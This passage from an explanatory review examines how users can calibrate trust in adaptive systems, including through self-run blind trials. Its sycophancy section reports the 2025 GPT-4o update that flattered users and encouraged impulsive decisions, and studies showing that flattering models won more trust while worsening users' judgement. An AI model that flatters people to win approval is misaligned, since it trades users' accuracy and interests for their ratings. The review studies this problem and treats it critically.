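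Users who collect outcomes themselves should include some cases where they agreed with the system, because looking up only the disagreements can never expose an error they share with it. With the high-agreement speed-dating model, someone who predicted like the majority would have found no disagreements to look up and might have concluded that the model was perfect.

### Overestimated skill

Users need to know how often their own judgement is right, even if their errors are independent of the system's. Suppose the chat assistant picks the right answer length 90% of the time and the user judges lengths correctly 60% of the time. The user will then agree with 58% of its choices. If they believe their own judgement is right 75% of the time and adjust for the errors they expect to make, they will conclude that the assistant is only 66% accurate and trust their own judgement over the assistant's.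 If they then override every choice they disagree with, 60% of the final choices will be right instead of 90%.

*Knowing About Knowing* tested whether people who overestimate their performance rely too little on AI advice. The experiment's 249 participants answered difficult questions about logical arguments. For each question, they chose one of four answers, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. After every set of six questions, they estimated how many of their final answers were correct. The AI answered four of the six questions in each set correctly.

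Participants who overestimated their scores relied less on the AI than those whose estimates were accurate. The researchers connect this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who are less skilled at a task overestimate how well they do it. On this account, these participants discounted the AI's advice because they overrated their own answers.

Some of the link may run the other way, from reliance to overestimation. Participants estimated their final scores after seeing the advice, not how well they would have done alone. Suppose two people would each get two of the six questions right alone, and both estimate a final score of four. One follows the AI throughout and gets four right, so the estimate is accurate. The other ignores the AI and gets two right, so the estimate is two too high, even though the two people differ only in their reliance. Asking participants to estimate their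 unaided score before they saw any advice would avoid this problem.

To correct overestimates, the researchers gave some participants a four-question tutorial between the two sets of questions. After each tutorial question, participants saw the correct answer and, if their choice was wrong, an explanation of why. The other participants answered the same four questions without feedback.

The tutorial made people's estimates of their own performance more accurate. People who had overestimated themselves came to rely on the AI more appropriately, although the paper's introduction describes their improvement in appropriate reliance and performance as limited and not statistically significant. People who had underestimated themselves relied on the AI less appropriately after the tutorial and performed worse. The researchers suggest that these participants learned they were better than they had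 thought and wrongly concluded that they were better than the AI.

The choice of questions may also explain the result. The AI was right on only two of the four tutorial questions, compared with four of six in the main sets. Only participants with feedback could see that it had failed half the time. Some of them may have relied on it less because the tutorial made it look less accurate than it was in the main sets. To calibrate trust, a tutorial needs to show both the user's accuracy and the system's, with examples that represent both fairly.

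In the same experiment, highlighting the parts of each argument that had most influenced the AI did not clearly improve people's reliance on the AI or their estimates of their own accuracy. A user can read why a system chose an answer without learning how often their own answers are right.

### Mistakes in marking results right or wrong

A tool that relies on the user's verdicts will pass on the user's mistakes. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. When the user is the oracle, researchers call a wrong verdict an oracle mistake. Phalgune's *Garbage in, garbage out* is about these mistakes.

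Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers*, counted such mistakes among 20 students with no programming experience. The students tested and repaired two spreadsheets, a gradebook and a payroll, to which the researchers had added errors made by other users. They used the colour-based testing method described earlier, in which a check mark approves a value. They could also reject a value with an X, and the tool then shaded the cells most likely to have caused the problem.

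| Spreadsheet | Approvals that were wrong | Rejections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gradebook | 9% | 6% |
| Payroll | 21% | 3% |

Approvals were less reliable than rejections, especially in the payroll, which the researchers had designed to be harder. This may be because people approve a number when it looks plausible but reject one only after noticing a specific problem. In the message-sorting experiment described earlier, approvals were more reliable than rejections, so tool designers cannot assume that either kind of verdict will always be less reliable.

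At least one wrong mark affected 74% of the debugging sessions, which ran from a student's first rejection to their next attempt at a repair. A low rate of mistakes can affect many sessions because each session draws on several marks. If one mark in ten is wrong and mistakes are independent, a session that uses 13 marks has about a 75% chance of including a mistake. Ruthruff and Burnett (2005), in *Six Challenges in Supporting End-User Debugging*, report an earlier study in which 4.3% of marks were wrong, yet these affected 60% of participants' success in finding errors.

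Ruthruff and colleagues also used the students' recorded marks to compare three ways of deciding which cells to shade. They scored each one by how much darker it made the cells with errors than the other shaded cells. A score below zero means that the correct cells were darker on average, so the hints pointed the wrong way. These are the scores for sessions that included at least one wrong mark:

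| Marks the tool uses | Gradebook, first rejection | Gradebook, last mark | Payroll, first rejection | Payroll, last mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All marks that involve the cell | 1.10 | −0.11 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Only marks with no other mark in between | 1.42 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Only current marks on the cell and those that use it directly | 1.56 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.16 |

In the gradebook, the hints got worse as students added marks, and with the method that used all marks, they ended up slightly misleading. Across all gradebook sessions, including those without mistakes, the same method ended at 0.27, which suggests that the wrong marks caused some of the decline. But they can't be the only cause, because the payroll hints did not get worse in the same way.

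The simplest of the three methods, which used only current marks on nearby cells, did best at the end in both spreadsheets, though its lead over the middle method in the gradebook was tiny. It plausibly did best because a wrong mark has less effect if the tool does not keep counting it against distant cells. The differences between the methods were clear in the gradebook but marginal in the payroll, and only 13 and 10 students contributed to the two comparisons.

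Another safeguard is to let an approval lower suspicion without removing it. Some tools for professional programmers stop searching any part of a program that contributed to a correct result. If the user approved that result by mistake, the tool may rule out the part that contains the error. Ruthruff and colleagues instead kept cells that contributed to an approved result under low suspicion, which later marks could raise again.

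Expertise does not remove the problem. In *Oracle Improvement* (2019), software developers judged whether an automatic test rule raised false alarms, missed real errors or did neither. They were right 29% of the time, less than the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. Judging a rule for detecting errors is harder than judging one spreadsheet value, but it resembles what users do when they approve a written description of an adaptation rule.

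Tools can instead combine the user's verdicts with other evidence. Davis, Wei and colleagues (2025) built *TerzoN*, a testing tool that uses several ways of judging whether a result is correct, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. People using it found 72% more bugs than those using a comparison tool. The two tools differed in other ways, so some of the gain may have come from the interface. A mail filter could use the same approach by asking users to look again when they mark a message as junk but have replied to its sender before.

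### Readings that change how people feel

A system can also influence the feelings that users rely on to judge it. In *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia* (Semler and Harvey, 2005), 22 people with insomnia were told on waking, on three consecutive mornings, that they had slept well or badly. Movement sensors detected no difference in how they had actually slept, but participants had more negative thoughts on days when they were told they had slept badly.

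In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) used a watch to give 63 people with insomnia false feedback about their sleep, imitating a consumer sleep tracker. They randomly assigned participants to see a reading of either good or bad sleep when they got up. The readings biased participants' reports of their daytime symptoms. People with insomnia may take such readings more seriously than others do, so the effect on healthy sleepers could be smaller.

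These experiments go further than those in which people rated a sham AI highly because they expected it to help. Here the system gave users a new reading about their own bodies. Bad news about sleep can make a person feel worse, so participants may have reported their feelings accurately. But they would be wrong to treat those feelings as independent evidence that the reading was right.

Suppose a sleep tracker dims the bedroom lights early on some evenings and displays a high sleep score the next morning. The dimming does nothing, but seeing a high score raises the user's rating of how rested they feel by half a point. Ratings will therefore be higher after evenings with dimming, and the user will attribute the increase to the lights, even though the score caused it.

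Users can reduce this bias by writing down how rested they feel before looking at the score. Gavriloff and colleagues also collected symptom reports just before showing the feedback, which gave them a baseline that the day's score had not influenced. Earlier scores can still have an effect, because a user who has seen high scores all week may wake up expecting to feel rested. The morning's score can also affect how the user feels later in the day. To assess those later feelings without this influence, the user needs the tracker to hide the scores until the end of the period.

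### Approval and flattery

The systems above influenced their users' judgement without having learned to do so. A system that learns from approval can learn to produce whatever makes users approve, including flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users give a thumbs-up to 85% of wrong answers that flatter them and 70% of right answers that contradict them. A system that maximises approval will learn to prefer the flattering wrong answer to the contradicting right one, and more ratings will make it learn this more reliably.

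OpenAI described such a case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised users excessively, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

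The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But it concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also concluded that user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the ratings' effect.

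A user trial before the release did not reveal the problem, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. This is another case of shared error, because the training rewarded what users liked and the trial measured the same thing. A flaw that users liked could therefore pass both, and a larger trial would have had the same bias.

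OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when user trials look good. These remedies add a standard that does not depend on users' approval. They also require someone to decide what counts as flattery, which is easy when a model praises an absurd business plan and harder when it comforts someone who is upset.

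Experiments have since measured how flattery affects trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied 1,604 people who considered conflicts with others, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a language model. People who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who received less flattering ones. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

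Participants in this experiment trusted the model more, and rated it more highly, when it took their side regardless of the facts. This gave them no reason to expect better advice, because such agreement is not evidence about who was right. The experiment does not directly measure calibration, since nobody could establish who was right in each conflict. Some participants may have had good reason to feel vindicated.

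Users can test whether an assistant favours whoever is describing a dispute, even if they don't know who is right. They can describe the dispute from their own side and ask who is right, then present the same facts from the other person's side in a separate conversation. If the assistant sides with the narrator both times, at least one of its verdicts is wrong. If this happens in 8 of 20 disputes, at least 8 of the 40 verdicts are wrong, an error rate of at least 20%. The true rate could be much higher, because the test misses disputes in which the assistant sides with the wrong person both times. Unlike a user's rating, though, the result doesn't depend on which verdict the user would like to hear.

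## How can users run a fair trial of an adaptation on themselves?

Users who know when an adaptation is active can hardly keep that knowledge from affecting their ratings. Doctors face the same problem when testing whether a treatment works for one patient, and some use a single-person (N-of-1) trial. The patient switches repeatedly between the treatment and a comparison, ideally without knowing which is which, and compares the results. The method suits software because a program can do the switching and keep the schedule secret from the user. According to *Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (2023), Netflix and LinkedIn already use such designs to test their recommendation and matching algorithms. Users could run the same kind of trial for their own purposes.

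### Designing the trial

Suppose a user wants to test the chat assistant's rule for choosing between brief and long answers. They should first decide what would count as success. The guide *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* includes this decision in the first step of planning. Here, the measure could be the average rating of a day's answers, from 1 to 7. If the user also tracked reading time, follow-up questions and mood, and then picked whichever measure looked best, they would be more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. With four independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

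When the rule is off, the assistant should pick lengths at random but give the same share of long answers as the rule does. If it gave only long answers, the user would notice at once. With equal shares, the user can't identify the rule just by counting long answers, and any bias towards long answers affects both averages equally.

The software groups the days into pairs. It uses the rule on one day of each pair and random lengths on the other, and a coin flip decides which comes first. The random order keeps practice and regression to the mean from systematically favouring either condition.

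Whether to hide the schedule depends on what the user wants to know. *Conduct and Implementation of Personalized Trials in Research and Practice* argues that blinding, or keeping people unaware of which treatment they are getting, is often unnecessary because many patients care about the total effect, including any placebo effect. A user who only wants to enjoy the assistant more could reasonably leave the schedule visible for the same reason. But a user who wants to know how far to trust the rule has to separate the rule's effects from the effects of their own expectations, so the schedule should stay hidden until the end.

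Carry-over occurs when the effect of one period lasts into the next. Medical trials often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout period, to let the first one wear off. *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* explains that strong carry-over makes a real difference harder to detect. An answer's length doesn't directly affect the next answer, but a frustrating day might leave the user in a bad mood the next morning, so they could ignore the first few ratings of each day. The assistant should also stop learning from the ratings during the trial so that the rule being tested doesn't change.

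Finally, the user fixes the number of days in advance and doesn't look at the results until the trial ends. Suppose the rule is useless, so each pair of days is equally likely to favour either side. Over eight pairs, the rule has a 14% chance of finishing at least three pairs ahead. But it has a 29% chance of being three pairs ahead at some point, so a user who checks after every pair and stops as soon as the rule is three ahead doubles the risk of being misled.

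### A sample result

After 16 days, the software reveals the schedule and the average ratings. (The numbers are invented.)

| Days | Order | Rule | Random lengths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Rule first | 5.4 | 4.8 | +0.6 |
| 3–4 | Random first | 5.2 | 4.9 | +0.3 |
| 5–6 | Random first | 5.5 | 4.7 | +0.8 |
| 7–8 | Rule first | 4.7 | 4.9 | −0.2 |
| 9–10 | Random first | 5.1 | 4.6 | +0.5 |
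| 11–12 | Rule first | 5.4 | 5.0 | +0.4 |
| 13–14 | Rule first | 4.9 | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| 15–16 | Random first | 5.6 | 4.9 | +0.7 |

The rule's average is higher by 0.375 points. To see how easily luck could produce this difference, the software can calculate the difference under each of the 2⁸ = 256 schedules that eight coin flips allow. If the rule had no effect, the user would have given the same ratings on the same days under any schedule. Only 10 of the 256 schedules (3.9%) would then have produced a difference of at least 0.375 points in either direction.

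The user can conclude that they probably rate answers higher when the rule sets the length than when the length is random, at least for the kinds of question they asked in those 16 days. The size of the benefit is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.7 points. The trial does not show how often the rule picks the right length, or whether the rule would do better than always giving long answers.

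To find out whether the trial improved their calibration, the user must have written down a prediction beforehand. If they expected the rule to add a full point, they should now think less of it, because the trial found a benefit but a full point lies outside the interval. A user who expected no benefit should now think more of the rule.

### Testing advice about sleep

*SleepCoacher* (Daskalova, Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that guides people through experiments of this kind. A phone on the bed records movement and noise, and the user rates each morning how refreshed they feel. The system looks for the strongest correlation in that person's data. If they fall asleep faster when their bedtime is regular, for example, it advises them to keep a regular bedtime. Sleep clinicians had edited and ranked the possible recommendations. The user goes about five nights without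 following the advice, follows it for five, repeats the cycle, and then receives the result by text message.

In the main study, 17 students tested two recommendations each. The targeted aspect of sleep, such as the time taken to fall asleep, improved in 22 of the 34 cases. If the advice had no effect, we would expect about 17 improvements, and luck would produce 22 or more about 6% of the time.

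Students who followed the schedule closely had better results. Sleep improved in all seven cases with adherence above 80%, but in only 9 of the 18 cases with adherence below 60%. Daskalova and colleagues conclude that people benefit more when they adhere more. This may be true, but a quiet fortnight might make it easier both to follow the schedule and to sleep well. A stricter test of whether the advice had worked required at least a medium-sized effect and a confidence interval that supported it. Only two of the seven cases with adherence above 80% passed, and none of the nine with adherence between 60% and 80% did.

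Students were told by text message that the advice had helped whenever the average had improved, whether or not the change passed the stricter test. This could increase trust in a recommendation without making it more accurate. The study measured sleep, not calibrated trust. The schedule always began without the advice, and the students knew when they were following it, which is hard to avoid with something like earplugs.

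An earlier four-week study with other students compared what people felt with what the phone recorded. In 20 cases, students thought a recommendation had improved their sleep, and the data showed an improvement in 11 of them. In the other 14, students felt no improvement, but the data showed an improvement in 8. Feelings and data therefore matched in 17 of 34 cases, or half, as we would expect if they were unrelated. Each recommendation lasted only three nights, so the recordings may have been as unreliable as the feelings.

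### Trials that people finish

Later tools tried to make such experiments easier to complete. Daskalova, Yoon and colleagues (2020) released *SleepBandits*, a free app with 26 experiments, such as wearing socks to bed or listening to an audiobook. Each evening it picks one of two conditions at random, but it increasingly favours the one that has worked better so far. After a few nights it displays a result, such as a 76% chance that the user sleeps better without socks. Users benefit from the better condition sooner, but have fewer nights in the other condition to compare it with.

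Of the 365 people who tracked at least one night, 48 (13%) reached a result. The researchers had randomly assigned users to see a result after at least four nights or at least ten. They report that 17% of the four-night group and 7% of the ten-night group reached one, although these percentages imply more than 365 users in total. The four-night group did better mainly because they needed fewer nights, since about 14% of each group tracked ten nights or more.

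A result after four nights is also very weak evidence. Suppose earplugs make no difference and a user tries two nights with them and two without. By chance, both nights with earplugs will be better than both nights without in one trial out of six, and worse in another one out of six. When the researchers applied a conventional statistical test to the data, none of the 48 results was significant, so the answers the app gave some people may not have been usable.

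Users followed the nightly instruction 60% of the time on average. Daskalova and colleagues report that adherence in earlier tools ranged from 22.5% in QuantifyMe to 95% in TummyTrials, with SleepCoacher at 53%. Only one of QuantifyMe's 13 participants completed an experiment. TummyTrials, which helps people with irritable bowel syndrome test which foods affect them, may have had higher adherence because it used a 12-day schedule and researchers helped participants choose what to test. *From Wearable Data to Personalized and Actionable Health Insights* (2026) also describes Self-E, an app that extends guided experiments to nutrition, exercise and meditation.

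SleepBandits kept the nights when people ignored the instruction and counted them under whatever they actually did. This saves data but partly undoes the randomisation. Someone might skip the audiobook whenever they are exhausted, and exhausted people fall asleep quickly, so the audiobook would look worse than it is. An app could instead compare the nights by what it told the user to do. That comparison is fair, but it makes any real effect look smaller when people often ignore the instruction. Daskalova and colleagues suggest showing both results, so that users can see how much departing from the schedule matters.

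### Hearing aids that users adjust

Hearing aids offer a longer record of users testing settings on themselves. An audiologist normally sets how much the aid amplifies each pitch, using a hearing test and a standard formula. With self-fitting aids, users set the amplification themselves through an app, by taking a hearing test, choosing among ready-made settings or adjusting the sound until they like it.

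People who adjust the sound by ear often choose differently the next time. *Feasibility of hearing aid gain self-adjustment using speech recognition* reports that two runs by the same person typically differed by 10 to 20 decibels across the pitches, and an increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud. Averaging the pitches into a low band and a high band reduced the differences to between 5 and 6 decibels, similar to those in an earlier study. *Gain Analysis of Self-Fitting Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* found no significant change in amplification over time among 15 users, but they probably left their settings alone, so this doesn't show that they would have chosen the same ones again.

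Users who choose a different setting each time may still be choosing well if many settings work about equally well. In *Effectiveness of a Self-Fitting Tool for User-Driven Fitting of Hearing Aids*, people who compared their own settings directly with an audiologist's did not rate either significantly higher for loudness, familiarity or quality. *Self-Fitting Versus Professional-Fitting Hearing Aids* (Albazee, Alismail and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven randomised trials of whole fitting methods, with 1,092 participants, and found almost no average difference in the benefit people reported (0.01 standard deviations). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.44 to 0.46, so either method could have a moderate advantage, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

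A finding of "no difference" can easily mislead, as one of these trials shows. In *Effectiveness of an Over-the-Counter Self-fitting Hearing Aid*, De Sousa, Manchaiah and colleagues (2023) gave 64 adults the same hearing aid model, which either an audiologist or the user set up. After two weeks, people who had fitted their own aids reported 10.3 points more benefit on a 99-point scale, which the researchers considered meaningful. After six weeks the gap was 8.7 points, which they no longer considered meaningful. Participants knew how their aids had been fitted, and some may have reported more benefit because they were pleased with their own work. The self-fitting group also relied on an automatic hearing test in the app, so the trial provides little evidence about choosing settings by ear.

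### Satisfaction and placebo effects in hearing-aid trials

Humes, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Service-Delivery Model and Purchase Price on Hearing-Aid Outcomes*, separately measured several outcomes that other trials tend to merge. They gave everyone the same high-end aids for six weeks. Audiologists fitted one group, a second group chose among pre-programmed aids, and a third went through the same full procedure with an audiologist as the first but received placebo aids set to provide almost no amplification. The results cover the 154 people who finished.

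| Outcome | Audiologist | Self-selected | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in a speech test (roughly percentage points) | 21.3 | 26.6 | 8.7 |
| Reported benefit in conversation (difference in score) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Satisfaction with the aid (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.48 | 3.42 |
| Would keep the aids | 81% | 55% | 36% |

People who chose their own hearing aids understood speech at least as well as those fitted by an audiologist. Yet they were hardly more satisfied than the placebo group, and much less likely than the audiologist group to want to keep the aids. Anyone judging the settings by satisfaction would have underrated them. Keeping an aid is a form of reliance, and in this trial it was only loosely related to the quality of the settings. More than a third of the placebo group would have kept aids that amplified almost nothing, though some had a reason to, because 18 of the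 50 placebo aids had directional microphones, which by themselves seem to have helped people follow speech in the test. Humes and colleagues did not ask participants how much they thought the aids improved their hearing and compare the answers with the test results, so we don't know how well calibrated their trust was.

Even experienced users can form a firm preference between identical settings. In *Would a comprehensive hearing aid fitting process lead to placebo effects*, Wu, Dorfler and colleagues (2024) gave 30 people two fittings, one lasting up to an hour with many tests and the other about five minutes. Participants wore the aids for three weeks after each fitting, not knowing that the audiologist had swapped in the same aids with the same settings both times.

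When asked to judge only how the aids had performed, 22 of the 30 people preferred one fitting, with an average certainty of about 7 out of 10. One said the first fitting "sounded clearer". Of the 22, 14 chose the longer procedure and 8 the shorter one, so there was no clear favourite, and average ratings of the two were about the same. In an earlier study with a similar design, 34 of 40 people had a preference. Wu and colleagues attribute the preferences to placebo effects. Some may instead reflect a noisier month or a cold, since each person compared only two periods. In other studies Wu and colleagues review, labels such as "new" or "digital" did shift ratings in one direction.

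Repeating the comparison helps users distinguish a preference from a chance choice. A user with no preference must still pick a setting the first time, but would pick the same one in six hidden comparisons in a row only about 3% of the time. Consistent choices show that the user can tell the settings apart and likes one better, but not that it works better. In *Hearing Aid Amplification Schemes Adjusted to Tinnitus Pitch*, only 9 of 18 people preferred the setting that had most reduced their tinnitus (ringing in the ears).

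### Blind comparisons of language models

Xuan and colleagues tested assistants that had adapted to invented characters. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models tuned to the people who judged them. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models' answers two years earlier. Each person held four conversations, each with four models side by side, under neutral names and in shuffled positions.

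One of the four models was a standard version of Llama. The researchers had trained a second on everyone's pooled earlier ratings, and a third on the same ratings plus a learned profile of each individual. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the participant.

After one response, participants chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the standard one 22.0% and the one with the description 17.7%. After the whole conversation, they rated the individually tuned model 5.8 points higher than the standard one on a 100-point scale and the pooled model 4.3 points higher, so only about a quarter of the gain came from tailoring to the individual. A user who compared just the personalised and standard versions would have greatly overestimated how much their own profile helped.

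Participants also said which model felt most personalised, and in 79.4% of cases it was the one they preferred. The models ranked in the same order on both questions, so the standard model, which had no information about the participants, felt more personalised than the one that had a description of them. People seem to have taken an answer they liked as a sign that the model was personalised to them, so this feeling is a poor check on whether a system has adapted.

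Blinding prevents bias from beliefs about which version is which, but not other biases. An extra 100 characters in the first response raised its odds of being chosen by a factor of about 1.6. Participants also rated more flattering models higher, and training on ratings had made the models more flattering. Kirk and colleagues measured preference, but did not test whether the preferred answers were more accurate or whether participants trusted each model to the right degree.

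Individual participants also couldn't have learned much from their own four conversations. Someone with no preference would pick the same model in at least three of the four about 20% of the time. A user who wants a personal answer needs more comparisons, using their own questions. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes comparisons for simulated beginners in which an older or weaker model won on standard test questions, but GPT-5.1 won after the researchers rewrote the questions to suit those users.

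Longer trials also need a comparison because repeated use can itself change how people interact with a system. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked either a personalised or a plain language model for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how they interacted with the model came mainly from repeated use. Without the plain model, the researchers could have mistaken these changes for effects of personalisation.

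### When a personal trial is the wrong tool

Single-person trials work best when the problem is fairly stable and the effect starts and stops quickly. Slow effects require longer trials. The protocol *Therapeutic efficacy and immunoregulatory effect of Qiangji Jianli Capsule* compares a medicine for muscle weakness with a placebo in three pairs of four-week periods, with a week between periods, and takes 29 weeks per patient. Testing an assistant that gradually made its user a better or worse writer would be even harder, because the user can't unlearn a habit in a week. Kirk and colleagues raise a similar worry about the long-term effects of flattery.

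A user would need too many cases to detect a rare effect. If a mail filter hides one important message in every 1,000, a user would have to check about 3,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The developer can measure this rate much more easily by pooling results from many users.

The effort a trial takes also matters, since most SleepBandits users gave up within days even though the app did the arithmetic. Software can reduce the work by switching versions automatically and asking for one rating a day, but some adaptations matter too little to justify even that. For example, a user who dislikes the assistant's long answers can turn them off without running a trial.

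Some adaptations are too dangerous to switch on and off at random. Disabling an insulin pump's automatic dosing on days chosen by a coin flip, for example, could do lasting harm in a single day. A safer option for some systems is to record the new rule's choices without acting on them. A mail filter could label the messages it would have deleted and leave them in the inbox, so the user can count its mistakes. For a medical device, the comparison belongs in a supervised trial, where clinicians can step in and end the trial early.
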